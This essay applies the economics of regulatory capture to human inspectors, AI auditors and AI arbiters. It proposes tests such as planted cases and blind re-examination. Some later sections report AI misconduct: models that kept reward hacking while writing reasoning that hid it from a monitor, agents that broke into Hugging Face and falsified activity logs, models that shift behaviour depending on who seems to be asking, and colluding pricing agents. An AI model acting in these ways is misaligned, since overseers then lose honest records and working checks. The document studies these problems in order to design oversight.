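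The inspector example shows why rewards do not prevent this. Suppose the contractor's file on each job has 500 pages, the inspector has time to read 300, and one page proves that the job was easy. The inspector finds that page with probability 0.6, as before. If the contractor adds 500 pages of genuine but useless records, the probability falls to 0.3 and the buyer's saving falls from 30 per job to 15. The contractor gains the other 15, so padding the file is worthwhile if it costs less than 15. The inspector has not hidden evidence or taken a bribe. The same tactic might work on an AI arbiter, even though it reads faster than a human inspector.

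The buyer could limit the length of the file, but the contractor would then choose which pages to leave out. The buyer might do better to make the contractor bear the loss when nobody finds the evidence. If the price were 200 unless the contractor showed that a job was hard, the contractor would want its evidence to be short and easy to find. But a contractor that couldn't document that a job was hard would refuse it.

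Wagner's remedies for agencies follow similar reasoning. Courts could trust an agency's decision more when groups on all sides took an active part, which would give the agency a reason to keep the weaker ones involved. The government could appoint advocates for unrepresented people and let staff draft policy before interest groups weigh in. It could also set companies against each other, giving each a reason to expose what the others have buried.

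Access to regulators can be uneven. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that large institutions or corporations probably accounted for more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months. But volume alone does not decide the outcome. Kwak recounts that a US bank regulator received over 2,700 comment letters on its 2003 proposal to override more state laws. Most of the individually written letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of it.

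### Seeing things the industry's way

Kwak thinks that many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis sincerely believed that what banks wanted was good for the public. He attributes this to "cultural capture", in which an industry shapes officials' beliefs through social influence instead of evidence or reward. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this kind of theory with the classic one, in which some groups win because they have more at stake and can organise more easily.

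Kwak describes three ways in which it can work:

| Influence | How it works | Evidence from experiments and workplaces | Example from finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | People trust those they see as part of their own group | Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own randomly chosen platoon more | 148 former staff of financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to mid-2010 |
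| Status | People defer to those they admire, and copy them | Players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz | Nobel laureates supported financial innovation, and bankers were rich and glamorous |
| Relationships | People dislike disappointing those they will meet again | Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the colleagues who could watch them, if they often shared shifts | Regulators met bankers far more often than they met consumers' representatives |

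A regulator who will never take a job at a bank may still be subject to all three. Kwak describes a 2010 meeting at a large financial institution where a visiting executive mistook a bank regulator for a member of the new consumer protection agency, and the regulator corrected him, saying "No, I'm one of you."

The regulators may simply have agreed with the banks without being captured. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, said that the hard part of developing the idea of cultural capture was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and data on regulators' social lives are scarce.

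A case from the 1990s illustrates the difficulty. A California woman sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's regulator, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under federal law, the fees would then be subject only to the law of South Dakota, where the bank had put its card business. Twenty-five states supported the customer and fifteen supported the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The regulator may have come to share its banks' views. But it could also argue that one set of rules would make credit cheaper, and nobody could have shown at the time that this was unreasonable.

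The experiments, often with strangers and small sums, show that group loyalty and status affect how people treat each other, but not how much they affect a trained official with a file of evidence. Kwak expects the effect to be greatest when an issue is complex and the evidence is unclear, because officials then rely on people they trust. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a principal should worry less about an inspector who looks for delivery notes than about one who judges whether a risk is acceptable. A reward for proof also gives the first inspector a reason to search, even if they share the contractor's view that most jobs are hard.

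The principal can change who makes the judgements. Before 2010, none of the four main US bank regulators had consumer protection as its main task, and people rarely joined them to protect consumers. Congress then created a bureau for that purpose. Environmental regulators show that an agency's purpose can attract staff who start out sceptical of the industry, though some critics say that environmental groups have captured these agencies instead. Moving staff between posts should also weaken their relationships with the industry, but it would do little to reduce the influence of status.

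### Threats

An agent can also punish a supervisor by suing, complaining to the supervisor's employer, giving damaging stories to the press or, in some places, using violence. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who would choose good policies to win re-election if nobody interfered. When an interest group can harass them, they choose good policies only in some circumstances, so even an honest politician may make bad decisions.

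In *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead", meaning a bribe or a bullet), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) studied groups that can use both bribes and threats. In the inspector example, the buyer's reward of 50 for each proof is normally enough to prevent a deal. But if the contractor threatens to punish a report with harm that the inspector would pay 30 to avoid, reporting the proof is worth only 50 − 30 = 20 to the inspector, and favours worth a little over 20 are enough to buy silence. These favours cost the contractor a little over 40, so it keeps almost 60 of its stake of 100.

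To restore honesty, the buyer would have to raise the reward to 80. That would cost 24 per job and reduce the saving to 6. If the contractor could do harm worth 50, the reward would have to be 100 and inspection would save nothing. A threat that works costs the contractor nothing, because the contractor never has to carry it out.

Carrying out a threat after the report is in would usually cost the contractor money for no immediate gain. The threat, like the promise of a job, is therefore more believable if other inspectors are watching. De Chiara and Schwarz cite Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who showed that public information can help a firm make credible threats against whistleblowers.

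A higher flat wage does not help, because the inspector receives it whatever the report says and still suffers the harm only for honesty. A wage premium that the inspector would lose for dishonesty can help, but less than it appears to if the contractor can also get honest inspectors dismissed. Take the inspector who could collect favours worth 15,000 a year and has a 50% chance of discovery. A premium of 15,000 was enough to deter this. Suppose that the contractor responds to honest reports with a false complaint, and that the complaint costs the inspector the job with probability *q*. The premium then has to be

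0.5 × 15,000 ÷ (0.5 − *q*)

| Chance that a false complaint succeeds | Premium needed per year | Left of the 30,000 that inspection saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 18,750 | 11,250 |
| 20% | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 37,500 | −7,500 |
| 50% | No premium is large enough | – |

The more an inspector earns, the more they can lose from a false complaint. Their incentive to be honest depends on the difference between the risk of losing the job for dishonesty and the risk of losing it for honesty.

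Legal immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits or prosecution over their work, changes both risks. Dal Bó and his co-authors argued in 2006 that immunity from accusations of corruption can reduce corruption where courts are weak and malicious cases are possible. Suppose that false complaints succeed 30% of the time and that immunity cuts this to 5%. If it also lowers the chance of catching a dishonest inspector from 50% to 40%, the premium needed falls from 37,500 to about 25,700. But if it lowers that chance to 20%, the premium rises to 80,000. Immunity therefore helps where accusations are mostly made against honest officials, and hurts where courts can tell honest officials from dishonest ones. A principal with trustworthy courts would do better to pay the legal costs of officials who face complaints and to penalise false complaints.

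The 2006 model also predicts that threats make public office less rewarding, so fewer able people want it, and that violence against officials leads to worse government. Direct evidence about threats is harder to get than evidence about jobs, partly because a successful threat leaves no trace.

Threats and job offers would both be weaker if several supervisors decided jointly and no outsider learned how each had voted, because the agent would not know whom to reward or punish. The patent office's letters to law firms, by contrast, carry the examiner's name, so each firm knows whom to thank or blame. The principal would still need to see the individual votes to tell which supervisor had been lenient.

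## Testing whether a supervisor has been captured

A lenient supervisor may have taken a favour, given in to a threat or come to think like the industry, but it may also be short of staff, mistaken or right to be lenient. Favours, threats and shared views leave little evidence, so anyone judging a supervisor has to decide how much proof to require.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

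- what the public interest required, stated precisely enough that somebody could prove the statement wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry meant this to happen and did something that plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Suppose the city's inspectors find proof of an easy job 150 times a year instead of 300. The city can say that the public interest required it to pay 200 whenever the file proved a job was easy. If the jobs have not become harder, the drop is a shift in the contractor's favour. The last condition is met if the contractor paid or entertained the inspectors to win them over. It is not met if the inspectors simply came to like the people on site, although the city loses just as much.

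Carpenter and Moss require intent because an industry may gain from a policy by coincidence, through officials' mistakes or as a by-product of serving the public. They also reject motive as a substitute for intent. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel days before the father was murdered, detectives would want to talk to the son, but the quarrel alone would not be enough to convict him.

Some famous evidence of capture is weak. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney expected the Commission to lean towards the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter made a prediction.

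### Strong and weak capture

A captured regulator may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, express this in a formula. Capture is strong when

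*B* − *K* − *C* < η

where *B* is the benefit of the regulation, *K* is its cost, *C* is what capture takes away, and η (eta) is the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating.

In the inspector example, *B* is 30 per job, and the inspectors who found half as much proof cost the buyer 15 of that. If η is zero, their capture is weak when their wage is below 15 per job and strong when it is above 15.

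Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms try to weaken rules or their enforcement. The industries Stigler described, by contrast, sought rules that kept out rivals. Carpenter and Moss suspect that corrosive capture is now more common, and a lenient auditor would be an example of it. Abolishing the regulator is a poor answer to corrosive capture because the industry already wanted less supervision. If the capture is strong, Carpenter and Moss recommend replacing the regulator.

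### Cases that looked like capture

Moss and Carpenter think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers saw this as a favour to existing stations that feared competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision, with no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Wallach adds, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Moss and Carpenter's volume, that some broadcasters were the strongest supporters of a wider band.

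Some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had taken bribes and excessive gifts. This makes the agency look like a clearer case of capture, but Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also wanted it to favour production, so it might well have put drilling first without the collusion.

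Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that enforcement of mine safety rules varied with the agency's political leadership and with publicity about accidents, and that the industry's influence could not explain all of this variation. A lax period may therefore reflect how people voted.

These cases suggest what else to look for when a supervisor is lenient:

| Possible cause | What else to expect |
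|---|---|
| Error | Mistakes against the agent about as often as in its favour |
| Thin budget | Leniency towards every agent, which shrinks when the supervisor gets more staff or training |
| The principal's own wishes | Reasons given openly, and a change when the principal changes |
| Reliance on the agent for facts | Leniency mainly on complex questions |
| Capture | Most leniency towards the agents with the most to offer or threaten |

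The signs of capture and understaffing can overlap. If an industry persuades a legislature to cut an inspectorate's budget, it has captured policy, but the inspectors will behave like any others who are short of staff.

Moss and Carpenter also argue that principals can limit capture, because some agencies resist it better than others. In their volume, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three US public health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated than the federal firearms bureau was of gun dealers. He attributed this partly to the health agencies' own scientific expertise. Other safeguards in the volume include court review, press coverage, comments from state and local officials, and staff whose job is to argue against the agency's prevailing view. The comparison is suggestive, but some industries may have tried harder than others to capture their regulators.

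### Is the standard too strict?

Wallach objects that hardly any case could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition without controversy. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines off the main US routes, but they concede that capture is hard to prove even there. Wallach also points out that some contributors to the volume relax the standard. For example, Susan Webb Yackee infers capture from heavy and consistent business influence on US transport rules, without saying what the public interest required.

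The larger problem for someone in charge of a supervisor is that the parties try hardest to hide their intent. A firm can reward lenient officials with jobs without ever saying so. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some cases, but they consider false alarms the more common mistake.

The amount of proof required should depend on the action it would justify. Suppose that replacing the city's inspectors would cost 3 per job in lost experience, and that a tilt costs the city 15 per job. If the new inspectors would be sound, replacement is worthwhile once the chance of a tilt exceeds 20%, whatever caused the tilt. Prosecuting the contractor or abolishing inspection would require far better evidence. An article in ProMarket argues that courts are badly placed to decide whether influence amounts to capture, and welcomes US Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's proposal to have inspectors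 general, the government's internal watchdogs, assess it.

### Seeded cases and blind re-examination

A principal can measure bias in a supervisor's reports before it knows the cause by planting cases with known answers among the supervisor's ordinary work. If the city puts proof of an easy job into 100 files, an inspector who works as expected should report about 60 of them, and chance will rarely move the count by more than 10. An inspector who reports only 30 is searching less or hiding more than expected.

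Where the work involves judgement, the planted cases should include some that deserve to pass and some that deserve to fail. Suppose an auditor receives 50 of each. A careless auditor might wrongly pass 10 and wrongly fail 10, while one who favours the firms might wrongly pass 18 and wrongly fail 2. Both are right 80% of the time, so the principal can't tell them apart by overall accuracy. The principal can also give the auditor the same case under different firms' names to see whether the verdict changes.

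Planted cases can miss an inspector who sells silence one job at a time. The contractor doesn't know about the planted proof and so offers nothing for it, and the inspector reports it honestly. Re-examining a random sample of real cases, as the buyer's checker did earlier, catches these deals. The second examiner should not know what the first one reported or, ideally, whose case it is.

Suppose the city re-examines 200 of its "nothing found" reports, and that the second examiner finds proof on 60% of easy jobs, whether or not the first inspector found it:

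| First inspector | Empty reports per 1,000 jobs | Proofs found in 200 re-examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Searches normally and reports everything | 700 | 34 |
| Reports half as many proofs | 850 | 49 |
| Reports nothing | 1,000 | 60 |

A good inspector still misses things, so the city should compare the result with 34 rather than zero. The middle row would look the same whether the inspector searched half as well or hid half of the proofs found. Re-examination therefore shows how large the problem is, but its cause still has to be investigated. Re-examination also depends on complete records, because a second examiner can't find what the first one kept out of the file.

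### Two examiners for the same bank

A principal can also give the same agent to two supervisors and compare their findings. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013, final version 2014) used a US law that produces such comparisons. Banks with a state licence are examined by both the state and a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). For most of these banks, the two regulators take turns every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size.

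Because the timetable is fixed in advance, federal examiners do not arrive mainly when a bank is in trouble. A lasting gap between the two sets of ratings therefore has to come from the examiners. Both use the same scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe difficulty). Between 1996 and 2010 they changed ratings as follows:

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
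| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

A bank's rating tended to worsen under federal examiners and partly recover under state ones. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. The true gap was probably larger than the ratings show, because banks began adjusting their books in the six months before a federal visit.

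The gap between a bank's federal and state ratings cannot by itself show which examiners were right, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks whose past gap was one standard deviation wider were 40% more likely to end up in severe distress, and states with wider gaps had more bank failures. Banks did not lend less under federal examiners, at least in the short run. These results suggest that the state examiners were too lenient, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern does not prove causation and that the best rate of bank trouble is not zero.

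They then tested several explanations for the leniency:

- Local unemployment mattered most. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider, which suggests that state examiners were protecting local jobs and lending.
- States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, had narrower gaps.
- Standard measures of corruption in a state did not predict the gap.
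- States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners were earning those jobs through leniency.
- State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when a bank was one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay larger fees to state regulators, but they also employ more people and are harder to understand.

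Agarwal and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that industry capture could explain part of the difference between states, but in the 2013 version they report no support for corruption as the cause.

The state examiners would not count as captured by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nothing shows that the banks caused the leniency. They probably would count if capture means any lasting bias towards the supervised party. The answer also depends on who the principal is. A state legislature might want its examiners to go easy on local banks in a recession, while the FDIC might want them to be strict because it has to pay depositors if a bank fails.

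Comparing two supervisors does not reveal a bias they share, because they will agree. Agarwal and colleagues could check the ratings against later bank distress, but many principals have no such outcome to check against.

### What state laws require of AI auditors

Outside examination of AI companies is still mostly voluntary, but Illinois has made it compulsory from 2028. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. The Act's rules on the auditor are as follows:

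| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but pay may not depend on the audit's results |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises |
| Conflicts of interest | The report must name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts |
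| Who sees the report? | The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days and sends a redacted copy to the state |

The Illinois Act's audit rules don't limit how many years an auditor may serve one developer, require auditors to wait before taking a job there, or give the state a role in choosing auditors. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count. Although a developer may not pay more for a good report, it can hire a different auditor after a bad one, which gives auditors a reason to please their clients, as in Gujarat's old system.

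California and New York have no comparable rules because neither state requires an independent audit of developers' compliance. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved (Mayer Brown, 2025). They must also send summaries of some assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act shares California's core duties on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

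Even an honest auditor in Illinois could report full compliance with a weak framework, because the Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but the developer sets its own risk thresholds and safeguards. A developer might therefore gain more from keeping its framework vague than from winning over its auditor.

The developer's stake in the audit is also hard to measure. In the earlier example, a bad audit delayed a new model and cost the developer $200 million, but the Illinois audit rules don't make a model's release depend on the result. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which might cost a developer much more.

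### Exposure to capture in AI auditing

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

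Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can capture a regulator, as firms can. But ties to AI companies should make an evaluator lenient, while ties to people who fear AI should make it harsh. A person with both could lean either way, so their connections are a poor guide to their findings. Curi reports no finding that anyone at METR softened or exaggerated results.

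People also move between companies, funders and advisers on the rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) disclose where their contributors now work. Cuéllar, who wrote about independent health agencies for Carpenter and Moss, is now at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. Two writers are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries under SB 53.

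Some of this closeness is useful. Reiss (2014) argues that a close relationship can give an agency better information and improve compliance. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging models.

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports two objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called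 the arrangement a recipe for cultural capture. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to staff above all, so keeping them at a distance would leave them with less information.

All of this shows only exposure to capture. Evidence of capture would start with a finding that favoured a company more than the facts allowed, and none of these reports describes one. Companies' political spending shows that they care about the rules, but not that any auditor has bent them. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, though. Krywko notes that no agreed standard exists for a rigorous audit of an AI model, and without one it is hard to tell whether an audit is lenient.

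### Running the tests on an AI auditor

A state agency could begin with planted cases, which don't require the developers' cooperation. It could give auditors invented company records, only some of which contain known breaches of a safety framework, or a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. It could also test whether auditors treat clients more gently by giving them the same records under a large client's name and under an unknown name.

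Re-examination would be harder in Illinois. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the state is entitled only to a redacted copy. If the developer has also restricted copying and note-taking, the auditor may have few records for a second auditor to check. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. An official who could read both versions of a report could check whether a developer had kept such a promise.

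The model may also behave differently for different auditors. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models changed their behaviour on the same task according to who they seemed to be talking to. The changes were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. Two impartial auditors could therefore get different results because they introduced themselves differently. Before treating a gap between their results as evidence that one of them was biased, the agency would have to check that both had presented the same identity to the model.

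Comparing overall verdicts would also take years with so few developers. Suppose the law covers ten developers, and each year the state appoints auditors for five of them while the other five choose their own. If state-appointed auditors report a serious breach in 60% of audits and the others in 30%, five years of audits would be only just enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. The state would learn faster by sending two auditors to the same developer and comparing their judgements point by point. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, so ten developers would provide 100 pairs of judgements a year. Those pairs would not be fully independent, since one strict auditor could affect ten of them.

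## Using an AI system as arbiter

In the economic models, the supervisor is a person or an organisation of people. It wants something that the agent can give, and its pay and penalties affect what it does. It may hold evidence that others can check, and it can make a secret bargain and keep it. Nobody can directly change what it wants. Some of these assumptions fail when the supervisor is an AI system, which can help either the principal or the agent.

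### An AI arbitrator in use

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an AI arbitrator in September 2025 and opened it to users that November. It handles construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown describes it as the first AI tool from a major arbitration body that generates awards, where others had only issued guidelines on AI. AAA-ICDR trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and plans to extend it to other industries, other case types and larger claims. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes a system that reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, which a person then reviews.

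A model that learns from awards will learn any bias they contain. Nobody has shown that construction awards favour either side, but in the brokerage cases that Egan and colleagues studied, the whole pool of arbitrators had become friendlier to the firms. A system trained on those awards would have started out with the same bias.

Parties have to opt in to AI arbitration, which protects anyone who distrusts the system but may also favour experienced users. Unlike a homeowner with a single dispute, a contractor with ten disputes a year will soon learn which claims the AI arbitrator tends to reject, and can then decide in each case whether to agree to it or ask for a human arbitrator.

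The human reviewer is a second supervisor, and AAA-ICDR needs to know whether the reviewer actually checks the AI's drafts. If a reviewer changes only 1% of them, the drafts may be good or the reviewer may be signing them unread. AAA-ICDR could find out by planting drafts with known mistakes.

### What a party could offer

The best reason to think an AI arbiter is harder to corrupt than a human one is that it has no personal finances or career to protect. If favours are worth nothing to it, the transfer rate *k* is zero, and so is the reward needed for honest reports, which is *k* times the stake. In the inspector example, the buyer would keep the full 30 per job that inspection saves, minus the cost of running the system, compared with 15 before wages with a human inspector. A contractor would also gain nothing by hinting at a future job, offering hospitality or threatening to get the arbiter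 dismissed.

But *k* only measures the value of what a party pays, and training may have biased the arbiter towards a party that has paid nothing. As with the inspectors who came to share the contractor's view, the principal then has no offer to outbid and has to measure the bias instead.

### Rewards, bonds and penalties

A reward works on a human inspector because the inspector expects to enjoy it. An AI arbiter normally has fixed weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and it processes a promise of payment only as more text. It has no savings to put up as a bond, and nobody knows whether dismissal would matter to it.

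Rewards do change a model's behaviour during training, but they encourage whatever the checker can observe, as they did with the inspector who could forge soil tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models cheated at programming tasks and a monitor could detect the cheating by reading their written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

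Penalties are also difficult to apply to an AI arbiter. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest lower training scores, loss of tools and exclusion from a platform. They report a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. A large enough penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated this behaviour. But those programs were still learning, unlike an arbiter with fixed weights. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can copy a penalised model, change it slightly and release it under another name.

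The company that runs the arbiter is easier to reward and punish, because it can post a bond, pay fines and lose business. It could also bear risk more cheaply than an inspector can, which matters because risk was the only cost of preventing collusion in Tirole's factory. Its advantage in bearing risk depends on errors in different cases being unrelated. A company that guarantees 1,000 rulings by 20 people might expect a few claims a year, but if a single model made those rulings, one fault could bring hundreds of claims at once.

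### Hard evidence and repeatable rulings

If an arbiter decides a case from dated delivery notes, anyone can read the notes, so it makes no difference whether the arbiter is a person or a program. The arbiter's stated reasons are harder to verify. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can omit the actual causes of its behaviour, so a well-argued award does not prove that its arguments decided the case. Human judges can also give reasons that were not the real ones, but a model, unlike a judge, can be asked to decide the same case again with no memory of the first time.

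A principal can keep a copy of the version of the AI arbiter in use and give it the same file again with one detail changed, such as the parties' names. It can also run far more planted cases. The 100 files that the city planted for its inspector left a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 files would cut it to about 1 point. A principal can therefore test an AI arbiter more thoroughly before appointing it than it could test a human arbiter in years of work.

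Rerunning a biased model reproduces its bias, so the correct answers for the planted cases need to come from another source. The case files also have to look like real disputes, because Transluce found that leading models change their behaviour depending on who seems to be asking.

An AI party may also be able to tamper with the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, an agent had falsified the record of what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An arbiter would normally treat a computer log as hard evidence, but if one party is an AI agent that could access the system keeping the log, the arbiter should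 treat the log as that party's own statement.

### Who can alter the arbiter

A briber has to win over a human inspector, but several groups of people can change what an AI arbiter does without its consent:

| Who | What they can change | How a principal could check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights and later versions | Run the same test cases on every new version |
| Operator, such as an arbitration body | Instructions, choice of model, and which documents the model receives | Publish the instructions and keep a record of every change |
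| Party that pays for the arbiter | Which arbiter gets the work | Pay from a central fund and assign arbiters at random |
| Human reviewer | The final ruling | Plant drafts with known mistakes |

All these people have careers and bank accounts, so the ordinary theory applies to them, and the arbiter's *k* of zero offers no protection. They may also be easier to corrupt than a group of inspectors. Suppose 20 inspectors handle the city's 1,000 jobs and each has a 5% chance of reporting an attempted bribe. A contractor that wants to influence every job has to approach all 20, and the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If an AI arbiter handles all the jobs and one engineer, who is as likely as an inspector to report a bribe, can alter it unnoticed, the risk is only 5%. If 40 cities use the same arbiter, the engineer's help is worth 40 times as much to a contractor that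 works in all of them, and the risk is still 5%.

An AI arbiter and the people who run it can be captured separately. A model may favour one side even if nobody acted improperly, since the bias may come from its training data. A corrupt operator can also misuse a sound model by withholding documents from it or sending awkward cases elsewhere. Planted cases sent straight to the model reveal its bias but not the operator's misconduct. To detect that misconduct, the principal has to send planted cases through the operator, in the same way as real ones. Replacing the model also does nothing about a corrupt operator.

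The worst arrangement is one in which a party to the dispute also developed the arbiter, as when an AI company's agent breaks an agreement and an arbiter built on the same company's model decides the case. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains agents for performance not control how the overseers detect or punish collusion.

### Bias towards related models

Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, so they have direct evidence on how AI judges treat related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, each a group from one developer that shares much of its design and training. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers.

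| Family that wrote the answer | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 |

Support is the share of comparisons that the family's answers won, counting a split verdict as half a win. The average gap was 6.7 percentage points, or about 67 extra wins in 1,000 comparisons for the party with a related judge.

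Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is a misleading measure of this bias, because the answers differ in quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge seems biased by 16 points and the Yi judge seems unbiased, but Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same answers, just as the comparison of state and federal bank examiners kept the bank the same. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality.

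The bias may come largely from familiarity. Text from a related model was about twice as predictable, word for word, to the judge. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though they do not call familiarity the cause. Two human assessors agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, and adding their shared verdicts to the analysis of those comparisons left the family effect almost unchanged. Given that disagreement, their verdicts were a rough guide to quality.

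The order of the answers mattered more than the model family. When the researchers swapped the order, judges chose a different winner in 55% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 79%. Choosing at random would change the winner in 50%. An operator can cancel much of this effect by having the arbiter read each case twice, once with the claimant's documents first and once with the respondent's first, and sending the case to a person if the two rulings differ.

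Hiding the parties' identities helps with human examiners but does much less with AI judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied AI judges of medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet the Qwen judge still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, presumably because the judge was responding to the style of the text.

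Not all models show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. It found no family bias in Llama models, but Awuni and colleagues found a small one in the Llama models they tested. A principal therefore has to test the specific model it plans to use. The four model families that Awuni and colleagues tested date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may have more or less bias.

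These experiments also concern the quality of answers, which leaves much more room for taste than a question such as whether a delivery arrived by 1 March. The bias is likely to matter most when an arbiter has to decide whether work was "satisfactory" or an explanation "reasonable", especially if an AI agent wrote one side's submissions and a person wrote the other's.

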